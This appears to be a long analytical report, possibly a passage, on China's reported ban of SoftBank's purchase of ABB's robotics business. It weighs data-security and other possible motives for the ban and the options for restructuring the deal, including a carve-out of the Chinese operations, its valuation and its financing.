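A complete ban on remote access would be easy to check, because any connection from abroad would be a violation. It would also slow repairs. If the only specialist for a fault worked in Sweden, the factory would have to wait for her to travel. A milder rule would let her see the robot's screen during a repair, with a Chinese engineer watching and no recording or downloading allowed. This would suit occasional faults and make collecting thousands of hours of training data impractical.

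Audits would have to cover the software as well as the servers, and continue after the sale because the software would still be updated. An auditor would need to examine each update before it reached Chinese customers and compare the network traffic leaving the factory with what the company had declared.

The office could also have prohibited SoftBank from using Chinese customers' data to train AI without their consent, or from passing it to OpenAI. This condition would have addressed the reported fear most directly, but it would have been the hardest to verify, because nobody can reliably tell from a finished model whether a particular robot's records were in its training data. It would have worked only alongside the controls on access.

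American officials have rejected a package of this kind. TikTok offered to store American users' data with the software company Oracle, let outsiders inspect its source code and accept independent monitors. The US government concluded that it could neither trust ByteDance to comply nor check whether it had. In court it cited an estimate that Oracle would need three years just to review the code. A robot controller's software is smaller than TikTok's, and ABB has at most a few thousand industrial customers in China, compared with TikTok's 170 million American users. Monitoring ABB should therefore be easier, but the problem of trust is the same.

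It is not known whether SoftBank offered conditions or the office proposed them. For the data concern alone, a requirement to store data locally, supervise remote access and inspect updates looks workable, and it would have protected Chinese robotics data better than the present rules do under ABB. Such conditions would not have helped if, as press accounts suggest, the office also wanted ABB's intellectual property to stay in China or part of the business to have Chinese owners.

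### The American rule on bulk data

The United States has restricted data transfers in the other direction since 8 April 2025. A Justice Department rule limits access to sensitive data about Americans by six "countries of concern": China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule also applies to companies, wherever they are based, in which owners from those countries hold a stake of 50 percent or more.

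Both governments treat access to data as equivalent to a transfer. An engineer in Beijing who can open a database in Ohio has access under the American rule, just as the engineers in Sweden did in the Shanghai case. Both governments also worry about the quantity of data. The American rule covers, for example, the precise location of more than 1,000 devices or health data on more than 10,000 people over twelve months. It applies even if the company has encrypted the data or removed the names, because the Justice Department expects that an adversary could use AI to identify people again.

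The American rule covers only genetic, biometric, location, health and financial data, personal identifiers, and certain data related to the government. A car plant in Michigan could send a Chinese company records of every joint movement its robots make without triggering the rule, although separate export controls might apply if the records revealed controlled technology. China's definition of important data, by contrast, can include industrial records, and its export assessment applies whether the recipient is in Sweden or the United States.

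American companies can also check whether the rule covers their data by counting the people in a database and looking up the threshold, while a Chinese factory may have to wait for an official to tell it whether its data is important. The American rule prohibits selling bulk data to a Chinese buyer, but it lets a Chinese company invest in an American one that holds such data if the parties meet published security requirements, which include limits on access and yearly audits. The deal may still fail in an investment review by CFIUS, but the buyer knows in advance which data safeguards it has to offer.

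## Whether the data concern explains the ban

### What the press reported

The *Financial Times* is the only news organisation known to have reported China's reasons from its own sources. Its 5 November story relied on several insiders, according to trend.at, or "multiple people familiar with the matter", according to Tiarsmith. Both accounts cite these people for the refusal itself, but it is unclear how many also vouched for the reason. They may all have heard the reason in the same place, such as a meeting between the review office and SoftBank.

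Reuters appears to have repeated the story and credited the *Financial Times*, judging by how EconoTimes cites the two. No Reuters report found so far gives a motive from the agency's own sources, so Reuters does not count as independent confirmation. Bloomberg's report on the ban included an emailed statement from ABB. 凤凰网's *中国叫停软银54亿美元收购ABB机器人业务 软银AI扩张计划受挫* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report, gives no reason for the ban.

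On 5 November a reporter from the French agency AFP asked about the story at the Chinese foreign ministry's daily press conference. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, suggested asking the competent Chinese authorities, according to Eastmoney's *软银集团收购瑞士-瑞典合资企业机器人业务将被中国发改委阻挠？外交部回应* (2026). Chinese spokesmen often answer questions about other ministries' cases this way, so his reply is little evidence for or against the story.

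Summaries of the *Financial Times* story differ in important ways. Tiarsmith quotes an Indian business magazine's version, in which the regulator worried that data generated in China could train models "including those developed by OpenAI". Inside IT says only that OpenAI's models might be among them, and it presents security as one concern among others. It also describes the data as coming from "Robotikproduktion", or robotics production. If that wording is exact, officials may have been thinking of ABB's own robot factory in Shanghai as well as its customers' plants. ABB controls its factory's records outright, and they would reveal how to build a robot. A worry about those records would be hard to separate from the reported question of whether intellectual property had to stay in China.

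The accounts also differ on when SoftBank learned of the refusal. Inside IT reports that SoftBank still expected approval the week before the ban, while EconoTimes relays a report that it learned of the refusal that week. Both can be true if SoftBank received an informal warning late that week and the formal notice on 4 November.

### The argument from data

Nobody in the Chinese government has set out the data argument in public. To justify a ban, it needs roughly these five claims:

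1. ABB's robots in China produce sensitive or valuable data.
2. SoftBank's ownership would make it more likely that the data goes abroad.
3. The data would improve foreign AI models.
4. That improvement would harm China's security or its position in the world.
5. Nothing milder than a ban would prevent it.

Doubts about the separate claims compound. If an official considered each claim 80 percent likely, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. An official might still reasonably act on a one-in-three chance, because the ban does China little harm. ABB keeps its Shanghai factory and can go on selling robots, and ABB and SoftBank bear most of the loss. The Measures require a firmer finding, but no court will check the office's evidence.

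ABB probably holds little data that would interest a foreign government. Its connected services mostly collect data on the machines' condition, and many customers never connected their robots. ABB's robots are also a small share of those in Chinese industry. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted just over 2 million industrial robots at work in China in 2024. China accounts for around 30 percent of ABB's robotics business. If it has the same share of ABB's 430,000 installed robots, that is about 130,000 machines, or 6 percent of the Chinese total.

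Even a small share can include important factories, whose program backups and operating hours could be valuable. This claim holds for some of the data, though the press accounts do not identify which data worried the office.

The most serious objection to the data argument is that ABB is already foreign. Its general terms already let its companies abroad use Chinese customers' content to develop products. In March 2026, while it still owned the robotics business, ABB also agreed to build Skild AI's model into its robots. If China could accept a Swiss owner with those rights and that partner, it is not obvious why it could not accept a Japanese one. SoftBank would also have had a commercial reason not to pass recordings to OpenAI, because a Chinese carmaker that caught it doing so could buy its next robots from a Chinese company.

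The best reply is that ABB and SoftBank have different incentives. ABB earns its money from equipment, so misusing customers' data would endanger its largest robot market for little return. SoftBank has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, while ABB's robot sales in China are less than $700 million a year. SoftBank could rationally risk those sales if the data were valuable enough to its AI companies. As the owner, it could also decide what the next generation of controllers records, whereas Skild needs ABB's agreement for any change.

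The reply is stronger for data SoftBank might have collected later than for the records ABB already has. It also somewhat overstates SoftBank's incentive, because SoftBank owns only a minority of OpenAI. Most of the benefit from better OpenAI models would go to other shareholders, while SoftBank would bear the whole loss of the Chinese robot business.

The training experiments suggest that ordinary logs of repeated movements would add almost nothing to a foreign robot foundation model. An official could answer that ABB is starting to sell camera-equipped robots that run AI models, and that recordings from these would be useful. The recordings would also contain a variety of real parts and faults that a developer's own test site lacks.

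**Whether better foreign models would harm China.** If OpenAI obtained recordings from a factory in Shanghai, the factory would still have them and could share them with a Chinese AI developer. Chinese developers also have access to far more factories than ABB's customers run. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54 percent of the 542,000 installed worldwide, according to the IFR's *World Robotics 2025*.

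Chinese officials might want to protect that lead. If China's advantage in physical AI comes from having more factories to learn from, every foreign developer with access to those factories reduces the advantage. The National Security Law counts economic development as part of national security, so the office could treat a lost commercial lead as a security matter. That makes the security claim easy to support in law but also very broad, because the same reasoning would apply to any foreign company that learns something useful in a Chinese factory.

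Local data storage, supervised remote access and inspection of software updates would have dealt with most of the data risk without a ban. SoftBank might have evaded these controls and inspectors might have noticed too late, but China already accepts that risk with Tesla.

The data argument is therefore a reasonable ground for caution about SoftBank but a weaker one for a ban. It relies heavily on data that ABB's robots have yet to produce and on SoftBank's AI investments. Officials who cared only about the records the robots produce today would have had more reason to regulate ABB than to block the sale.

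### SoftBank's ties to OpenAI and the United States

China may have objected to SoftBank because of its American partners, whether or not any data moved. SoftBank wanted ABB's factory customers and worldwide sales network for its physical AI business, and OpenAI and Skild could have used them to sell models. If that was the objection, Chinese officials would object to any buyer closely tied to an American AI developer, and data safeguards would not change their minds.

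The timing fits this explanation. According to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* (2026), the NDRC announced in April 2026 that it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely, particularly to curb American investment and acquisitions. It blocked Meta's purchase of Manus the same month. The article adds that the NDRC had cited possible data transfers when it opened its review of the Manus deal, so the concern reported for ABB was not new.

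Analysts disagreed about China's motive in the Manus case. In NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), Dylan Loh, a political scientist at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, said that Beijing wanted to prevent leaks of talent, technology data and capital in AI and other strategic fields. In a *Newsweek* article carried by the Miami Herald, Ke Yan, head of the Singapore firm DZT Research, argued that regulators treated the sale as a technology export because the team, the model and its training data came from China. Winston Ma, in the same article, also stressed the movement of Chinese technology, talent and data offshore. Su, an analyst quoted by Chan and colleagues, put more weight on rivalry and said the ban "mirrors US export controls, entity lists, and investment curbs on China".

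None of them was talking about ABB, and their explanations do not apply to it equally well. Ke Yan's depends on technology that Chinese engineers developed, but ABB's robotics business began in Sweden in the 1970s, so most of its core technology did not come from China. Some of it may have been developed there, since ABB has a robotics team of more than 2,000 people in China, according to *中国否决软银54亿美元收购ABB机器人业务* (2026), an article from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). Zhou notes that Chinese regulators may require approval before source code, training methods or related know-how goes abroad, which could apply to whatever this team has developed. Su's explanation fits ABB more easily, because it requires only that China did not want to strengthen a group allied with American AI companies.

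ABB's partnerships with American companies are evidence against this explanation. ABB has worked with Microsoft on its cloud and with NVIDIA on simulation, and there is no public sign that China tried to stop either partnership. But a partnership is easier to end than an ownership stake. The security review also covers investments rather than software contracts, so officials who disliked these partnerships could not have used it to stop them.

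### The dispute with Japan

SoftBank signed the agreement when relations between China and Japan were better. Thirty days later, on 7 November 2025, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Under Japanese law, the government may use force in such a situation even if nobody has attacked Japan. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and demanded that she withdraw the remark.

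China then put economic pressure on Japan. It advised its citizens not to travel there and again stopped importing Japanese seafood. In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japan's military and to anyone who would use them to strengthen it. In February it barred such exports to 20 Japanese organisations, most of them connected with defence.

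According to the Sputnik article, Beijing was always more likely to reject the transfer of ABB's Chinese operation and the technology behind it to a Japanese buyer than any other part of the sale. The article does not mention Takaichi or cite anyone for this judgement, and Russia has its own quarrels with Japan, so it is better read as opinion than as evidence about the review.

If the dispute drove the decision, the office should also have been hostile to other Japanese buyers. The public record has too little information to test this. The only two publicly known prohibitions are of Meta's purchase of Manus and SoftBank's purchase of ABB Robotics, and Meta is American. No other Japanese acquisition is known to have failed in a Chinese security review since November 2025. But the office does not publish its approvals, so outsiders cannot tell how many Japanese buyers filed, or how many withdrew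 quietly after a warning.

The other evidence is mixed. FANUC and Yaskawa, two of the world's largest robot makers, are Japanese and have factories in China, so China has long accepted Japanese ownership in this industry. But the office reviews new investments, and those factories were built when relations between the two countries were better. Chinese officials openly linked several of the earlier measures to Takaichi's remarks, because pressure works only if the other side knows what it is for. They have not announced the ABB decision or linked it to Japan.

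The dispute may have mattered indirectly. An official who would have accepted conditions from a friendly country's company might have refused them from a Japanese one, or seen no diplomatic harm in blocking the sale. Switzerland's position fits this reading. Bilanz's *ABB in der geopolitischen Zange* (2026) points out that Switzerland had renewed its free trade agreement with China as recently as the end of October. Good relations with the seller's country did not prevent the ban, so the objection probably concerned the buyer or the business.

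### Protection of Chinese robot makers

The IFR's *World Robotics 2025* reports that Chinese companies supplied 57 percent of the industrial robots installed in China in 2024, up from 47 percent in 2023 and about 28 percent ten years earlier. 2024 was the first year they outsold foreign makers at home. The Sputnik article gives nearly the same figures, 47 and 58 percent, and attributes them to unnamed industry data. It also claims, without a source, that ABB once had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market, which is hard to believe because several large foreign makers were competing there.

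Foreign makers lost sales as well as market share. They supplied roughly 146,000 of the about 276,000 robots installed in China in 2023, and about 127,000 of the 295,000 installed in 2024. Their sales fell by around 13 percent while the market grew by 7 percent.

If China wanted to protect its own robot makers, we would expect officials to have tried to weaken ABB in China or bring it under Chinese ownership. The reported discussion of transferring parts of the business to Chinese owners fits this explanation better than any other. China would not need a Chinese owner to keep data in the country, and a transfer would punish Japan no more than simply refusing the purchase. The question of whether intellectual property had to stay in China also fits, because a local competitor would benefit from ABB's designs and software.

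But Chinese makers were already winning without this kind of help, and the ban leaves ABB in the market as a competitor. Officials might have feared ABB more with SoftBank's money and AI models behind it. Chinese robot makers compete largely on price, and software that makes a robot much more capable could let a foreign maker charge more again. This motive is plausible, but no account of the review mentions it.

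Weiß (2026) broadens this explanation in *ABB sitzt in Zürich, doch Peking sagt Nein zum Robotikdeal*. He argues that China now treats robotics as a strategic good, like chips, rare earths and AI models, and claims a say over it even when the companies are Western. In October 2025, he had called for governments to look very closely at robotics takeovers, with KUKA in mind.

The Chinese appliance maker Midea bought KUKA, a German competitor of ABB, after a similar debate. In 2016 Midea offered €115 a share, valuing KUKA at about €4.5 billion, and ended up with around 95 percent of the shares. German politicians worried that a Chinese owner would gain access to production data from KUKA's customers, many of them carmakers. The economics minister, Sigmar Gabriel, looked for a European bidder but found none, and his ministry decided not to open a formal review. Midea promised to keep KUKA's headquarters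 and jobs in Germany and to protect customers' confidential data until the end of 2023. The United States approved the purchase after KUKA arranged to sell its American aerospace business.

The German government accepted a written promise in a case with much the same data problem. No misuse of customers' data by Midea has become public. But Midea gained more control over time. KUKA's chief executive left in December 2018, before his contract ended, and Midea bought out the remaining shareholders in 2022. Midea's promises have since expired. KUKA also expanded production in China, near Midea's headquarters. A Chinese official could take the case as proof that safeguards work, or as proof that a country can gain a lot by buying a foreign robot maker and that a temporary promise does little to prevent this.

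### Bargaining with Washington or Tokyo

China might also have blocked the sale to gain something to bargain with. SoftBank matters to the Japanese government as one of Japan's best-known companies, and to the American government as a leading investor in American data centres. The trade truce that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in October 2025 was originally due to run until 10 November 2026, six days after SoftBank received its notice.

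A government that wants to bargain usually keeps its decision open and tells the other side what it wants. China did roughly that with Qualcomm's bid for NXP in 2018. In this case the office issued a formal prohibition that nobody can appeal, which is harder to give up in exchange for concessions than a delay. There is also no report that China asked Washington or Tokyo for anything in return. The United States may not itself have approved the purchase, so China would have had little reason to seek concessions from it in exchange for letting SoftBank proceed.

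Of the rival explanations, bargaining has the least support. SoftBank can still file a different plan, and an official hoping for concessions might count on that. But the timing alone is weak evidence of bargaining, because China and the United States were negotiating over one issue or another during most of the thirteen months between the signing and the ban.

### Why several motives can hold at once

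The ban may have no single reason. The review office answers to both the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce and can consult other parts of the government, so officials can agree on a prohibition for different reasons. A data regulator might worry about recordings from factories, an industrial planner might want ABB's technology to stay in Shanghai, and a diplomat who would normally speak up for a foreign investor might see no reason to do so for a Japanese one.

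A better question is which owners China would have accepted. The table lists SoftBank and some hypothetical buyers, and shows which of them China would have objected to under each explanation. It leaves out the bargaining explanation, which depends on what China wanted in return.

| Owner of ABB's Chinese robotics business | Data reaching foreign AI developers | Ties to American AI companies | Dispute with Japan | Protection of Chinese makers |
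|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABB's shareholders, through a spin-off | No | No | No | Probably not |
| A Japanese machine maker with no AI investments | No | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| An American fund that owns part of an AI company but has no use for robot data | Probably not | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A European manufacturer that trains its own robot models | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| SoftBank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

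Every objection applied to SoftBank's purchase at once, so the ban doesn't show which of them led to it. A decision on any of the hypothetical buyers would reveal more about China's motives.

The data concern is the only one of these explanations that somebody reportedly gave, which is some evidence for it. But it is also the easiest reason to give a foreign company, because it fits the purpose of a security review. Punishing Japan or helping Chinese competitors would be awkward to admit in a country that promises foreign investors equal treatment. The people who spoke to the *Financial Times* could have accurately repeated what officials told SoftBank without knowing the government's actual reason for the ban.

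## What the order covers and how the sale could be restructured

SoftBank and ABB both describe the order as a prohibition on acquiring ABB's robotics business in China. Radar Digital noted that in its 6 November statement, SoftBank neither ended the global contract nor proposed another way to complete it. But many headlines said that China had blocked the whole $5.4 billion purchase, and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities would stop the full sale. Neither the review office nor the companies have published the order, so outsiders cannot check its exact wording.

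The order's wording matters most if SoftBank gains influence over the Chinese business without buying it. For example, ABB might keep the Shanghai company while SoftBank's new robotics group supplies all of that company's control software. An order against buying shares or assets would allow this, but an order against gaining control might not, because the Measures count major influence over a company's technology as actual control. The companies would be wise to clear such a supply contract with the office in advance.

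### Why a local ban can stop a global sale

SoftBank agreed to buy all the shares of one holding company in Zürich. If that company owns the Chinese subsidiaries, SoftBank cannot buy it without buying them too. SoftBank also made the purchase conditional on Chinese approval, which normally means that neither side has to complete the deal until China approves it. Although companies can often waive a condition that protects only themselves, they cannot waive a government's prohibition, so SoftBank and ABB would have to change what is for sale.

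The companies could in theory ignore the order and close anyway. The office could then make SoftBank dispose of the Chinese business, and other authorities could penalise the companies' operations in China. ABB has a lot to lose there, with about 12,700 employees in the country, according to a *Financial Times* figure repeated by EconoTimes. That figure almost certainly covers all of ABB's divisions, although EconoTimes assigns it to the robotics business, which employs only about 7,000 people worldwide.

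ABB's robot factories are easier to separate than those of many global manufacturers. When it planned the spin-off, ABB described a "local-for-local" system with regional manufacturing hubs in Sweden, China and the United States. SoftBank could therefore supply Europe and the Americas without the Shanghai factory. But that factory is the hub for Asia, so to supply customers in countries such as Thailand, SoftBank would probably have to buy robots from it or ship them from Sweden at greater cost.

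### What a carve-out would have to divide

The carve-out is the option with the most support in press reports. The Saudi daily Al-Eqtisadiah reported it on 8 November, citing unnamed people, and EconoTimes' *ABB and SoftBank Weigh China Carve-Out After Robotics Deal Ban* (2026) followed two days later. The sale would exclude the Chinese operations while the companies continued to discuss the rest. In the simplest version, ABB would keep the Chinese business and SoftBank would pay less.

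ABB has been preparing since 2025 to separate robotics from the rest of the company, and had already included roughly half of the cost in its 2025 forecasts, according to *SoftBank agrees $5.4bn deal for ABB’s robotics division* (Summerfield, 2025). But a Chinese carve-out would also divide the robotics business itself, whose parts share products, software and engineers.

The Shanghai headquarters and factory are the easiest to assign, since they can stay with the Chinese company. The staff are harder to assign because ABB reportedly has a robotics team of more than 2,000 people in China, some of whom may develop products for the whole world. If a Shanghai team maintained part of the controller software that ABB also sells in Germany, SoftBank would have to hire that team's services or rebuild the team's knowledge elsewhere.

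Patents apply country by country, so ABB could keep the Chinese patent on an invention and sell SoftBank the European one. Each company would then need a licence to sell the product in the other's territory. SoftBank would also want rights to inventions made in Shanghai, and Chinese officials who wanted intellectual property to stay in the country might object to that even if ABB kept the factory.

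Software would probably cause the longest argument, because ABB's robots depend on the same programs for control and design. The companies could make a separate Chinese copy, but two teams would have to fix the same faults and the versions would slowly diverge. Sharing one version is cheaper, but it leaves the Chinese business dependent on a supplier that SoftBank owns.

The ABB group owns the ABB name and would stay in business both in China and elsewhere after the split. It could go on using the name for robots in China, while SoftBank would need a licence to use it elsewhere. Two unrelated companies might then sell the same robots under one name. A carmaker with plants in Shenyang and Munich might have a single contract covering robots at both, and would need the two suppliers to agree on prices, spare parts and software versions. ABB's own suppliers may also give discounts for volumes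 that neither half of the business could order alone.

ABB would have to separate its Chinese customer data by moving accounts, program backups and service records to systems that SoftBank's engineers could not access. If ABB's fleet comparison combines data from Chinese and foreign robots, ABB would also have to separate those records or delete the Chinese ones.

### Whether a carve-out would meet the data concern

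If ABB kept the Chinese business, SoftBank would gain no rights to Chinese customers' data under ABB's standard terms, because the Chinese company would not be a SoftBank affiliate. SoftBank also could not order that company to record more data. This would remove the main new risk from the sale.

The risk would be greatest in the first year or two. After a carve-out, the buyer and seller usually share some computer systems under a transitional services agreement while they build their own. If the robot cloud went to SoftBank and the Chinese business rented space on it, SoftBank's staff would run the servers holding Chinese factories' programs. The companies could avoid this by separating the systems before closing, though that would delay the sale.

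Repairs would remain a weak point for longer, because a specialist in Sweden who now works for ABB would work for SoftBank after the sale. A Shanghai factory that needed her could give her supervised access to one machine, wait for ABB to train its own specialist, or do without her. The Chinese company could inspect each software update and install it from its own server, but this would delay urgent security fixes.

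Even so, a carve-out would protect Chinese data better than conditions attached to SoftBank's ownership. Inspectors would monitor a few contracts between two companies, instead of an owner that could appoint managers and redesign the products. The two companies would also have a commercial reason to limit each other's access, because ABB would compete with its former division in some markets.

A carve-out would do much less to address the other suspected motives. SoftBank's physical AI business would still gain most of ABB's worldwide network. ABB would still compete with Chinese robot makers, although probably with less money and weaker access to new AI software.

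### What the Chinese business might be worth

If China's share of the robotics business, around 30 percent, refers to sales, and if value simply followed sales, the price would divide like this:

China: 0.30 × $5.375 billion = about $1.6 billion

Rest of the world: 0.70 × $5.375 billion = about $3.8 billion

But buyers pay for expected profit, and ABB has not published the Chinese business's profit. The whole division's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) were $313 million in 2024, and SoftBank's price is about 17 times that. The table uses the same multiple and the 30 percent share of sales throughout, and varies only the profitability of the Chinese business.

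| EBITDA per dollar of sales in China | Chinese EBITDA | Value of Chinese business | Value of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much as elsewhere | $55 million | $0.9 billion | $4.4 billion |
| The same as elsewhere | $94 million | $1.6 billion | $3.8 billion |
| One and a half times as much | $122 million | $2.1 billion | $3.3 billion |

The top row may be more accurate than the bottom one, because Chinese competitors have been taking sales from foreign makers and compete largely on price. Local production may lower ABB's costs enough to offset part of that pressure. A buyer would also consider growth, and would probably pay a lower multiple for a business that is losing market share to local rivals.

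The licence for ABB's technology could change the Chinese business's value as much as the market does. If the business had to pay SoftBank's company 5 percent of its sales for software and patents, the fee would be about $34 million a year. In the middle row, that would reduce its EBITDA from $94 million to $60 million and its value from $1.6 billion to about $1 billion. The $600 million difference would move to the business SoftBank was buying, even with the same factory, staff and customers. SoftBank and ABB therefore cannot agree on a price before they agree on the licence.

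The two parts may also be worth less separately than together. If duplicate software teams and administration cost an extra $20 million a year, the combined value would fall by about $340 million at the same multiple.

A smaller sale would not raise enough to pay for ABB's $5.5 billion purchase of Rotork. ABB expected about $5.3 billion in cash from SoftBank, which would have covered nearly all of it. A sale at $3.8 billion would leave a gap of about $1.7 billion before costs and taxes. ABB could presumably borrow that, but it would still own a Chinese robot business without the global division that now supports it.

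SoftBank's lenders might also want changes. Morrison Foerster (2026), SoftBank's law firm, describes financing for the purchase of the global business that consists of term loans of €825 million and $800 million and a €293 million credit line. The term loans come to about $1.75 billion, or 5.6 times the division's 2024 EBITDA. Without the Chinese business, they would be 8 times EBITDA, assuming that business is as profitable as the rest. If the lenders are relying on the robotics business to repay them, they may ask for a smaller loan or a higher interest rate.

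### A Chinese owner or a separate listing

ABB could sell the Chinese business to a Chinese company instead of keeping it. This is plausible because officials are reportedly interested in passing parts of the business to Chinese owners, though no buyer has been named. A Chinese buyer would not need a foreign investment security review, and it would keep customers' records under domestic ownership. ABB would also get cash for the part that SoftBank could not buy.

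The Chinese business might sell for a low price, because every bidder would know that a foreign buyer had just failed and that ABB had twice arranged to leave the industry. Chinese robot makers could make the best use of the factory, but a large one might need merger approval, and would gain ABB's designs along with its customers. SoftBank would then be buying a business whose former Chinese branch could become a strong competitor in other countries. ABB could forbid exports in the licence, but it would have to enforce the ban.

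SoftBank has had trouble with such an arrangement at its chip designer, Arm. In 2018 Arm sold 51 percent of its Chinese subsidiary to a group led by Chinese investors for $775 million. Two years later the subsidiary's board voted to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu, but he refused to leave and kept control until 2022, partly because he held the company's official seal. Arm kept earning money from the business, and in 2023 it told investors that the Chinese company was its largest customer and that Arm did not control it. A SoftBank-owned robotics group that licensed software to a Chinese owner would depend on that owner in the same way.

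A stock market listing would spread ownership of the Chinese business among many investors and let ABB sell its shares gradually. A listing would suit Chinese officials best if domestic investors ended up with control. But the business has never been independent, so it would need its own accounts, managers and contracts before it could list. Hong Kong's main exchange normally expects a record of three financial years. ABB can reconstruct the division's past accounts, but it cannot easily show investors how the business would perform under a software licence that nobody has yet negotiated.

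### A new application to Beijing

According to AiSeek's summary of press reports, SoftBank was reviewing what had gone wrong and whether it could ask for Chinese approval again. The Measures do not forbid a new filing, but SoftBank would have to offer something the office had not already rejected, such as an independent Chinese data company, a minority stake for a local partner or a promise to keep certain patents in China.

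This is the only option that could give SoftBank the whole business at close to the agreed price. It also depends most on knowing why the office refused. If the office identified the data concern in its notice of 4 November or its earlier questions, SoftBank's lawyers can design a plan to address it, but if the office objects to SoftBank itself, no change to the plan will help.

A new review might also finish too late for SoftBank's schedule. In August, Eastmoney reported that SoftBank expected to close the purchase within its fiscal year, which ends on 31 March 2027. If SoftBank submitted a complete filing on 4 January 2027, a full review of 105 working days would run into June, even without a pause or an extension. SoftBank could close on time only if the office approved the purchase at the end of the general review, within 45 working days, which would be surprisingly quick for an investor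 it had just refused.

### Another buyer or a listing for the whole division

If SoftBank gave up, ABB could look for another buyer for the entire division, though no rival bid is publicly known. A new buyer would need fresh approvals in Europe, the United States and China, and would have more bargaining power than SoftBank had. It would also have to match a price of 17 times EBITDA for a division whose revenue fell in 2024. SoftBank may have been willing to pay that much because it expected benefits for its AI companies that an ordinary machine maker would not get.

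A sale to a Chinese company could overcome Beijing's objections but meet stronger ones elsewhere. Western governments have been more cautious about Chinese purchases of industrial technology since Midea bought KUKA, and American approval would be especially hard to get. A European buyer would face fewer political objections, but a sale to a large robot maker could raise competition concerns.

ABB could also revive its April 2025 spin-off plan, which needed shareholder approval. ABB's shareholders would receive the shares in the robotics business, so no new investor would gain control, and Chinese officials would have much less reason to object than they did with SoftBank. ABB would not need to separate the Chinese business from the rest or negotiate a licence between them.

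However, ABB would receive no purchase price. It could sell some of the shares to the public instead, but the amount raised would depend on the market, and a large single buyer might reappear later. ABB originally allowed about a year between announcing the plan and the first day of trading. It has since completed part of the separation, so a second attempt might be faster, though it still would not provide cash for Rotork soon.

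For ABB, listing the whole division is the simplest alternative if it can finance Rotork some other way. A carve-out is more attractive if ABB needs SoftBank's money and is willing to run the Chinese business for several more years. SoftBank would get nothing from a listing.

### The break fee, the market and the state of the talks

Large purchase contracts often include a break fee, which one side pays the other if the deal fails for certain reasons. Neither ABB nor SoftBank is known to have disclosed one. For a rough sense of scale, Qualcomm paid NXP $2 billion when its purchase of NXP failed in 2018, about 4.5 percent of the purchase price. The same percentage here would be about $244 million. If SoftBank owes a fee when a regulator stops the sale, ABB can demand better terms for a carve-out, because SoftBank would lose money by abandoning the deal. Otherwise, SoftBank can ask for a steep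 discount or leave.

The stock market's reaction is weak evidence about the likely outcome, because the ban was not its only cause. After the news of the ban, SoftBank's shares fell about 5 percent during trading on 5 November and closed down 6.8 percent. RYT9's *หุ้น SoftBank ร่วง 5% หลังจีนขวางแผนซื้อธุรกิจหุ่นยนต์ ABB* (2026) compared the 5 percent fall with a 0.5 percent drop in Japan's Nikkei index, and attributed it to both uncertainty about the ABB purchase and Arm's weaker-than-expected forecast for the current quarter.

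Much larger events soon moved SoftBank's shares again. They rose nearly 14 percent on 10 November, before the company published its quarterly results (Kageyama, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, 2026). The next morning they fell by as much as 11 percent before partly recovering (Morningstar, *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss*, 2026). SoftBank had announced a net loss of 1.115 trillion yen, or about $7 billion, for the three months to September, when analysts had expected a small profit. The loss included $3.7 billion from changed plans for power equipment at American data centres.

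SoftBank thus lost more in one quarter than it had agreed to pay for ABB's robotics business. Investors also saw its debt as riskier. In October, EconoTimes reported that the annual cost of insuring SoftBank's debt against default for five years had reached 4.32 percent, the highest since November 2022. These pressures could make a smaller, cheaper purchase more appealing, or make it easier for Son to drop the deal. The chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, explained the equipment losses when SoftBank reported its results, but the company is not known to have said anything new about ABB that day.

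The companies' last known position, from early November, is that they are in close contact and working on the transaction. Radar Digital reported that SoftBank had promised to announce any decision it must disclose to the market. By early December neither company was known to have announced a revised contract, a new filing in Beijing or the end of the sale. Even a signed carve-out would not complete the sale, because ABB said after the ban that the transaction still needed regulatory clearances, and the United States may be among the countries that have yet to decide.
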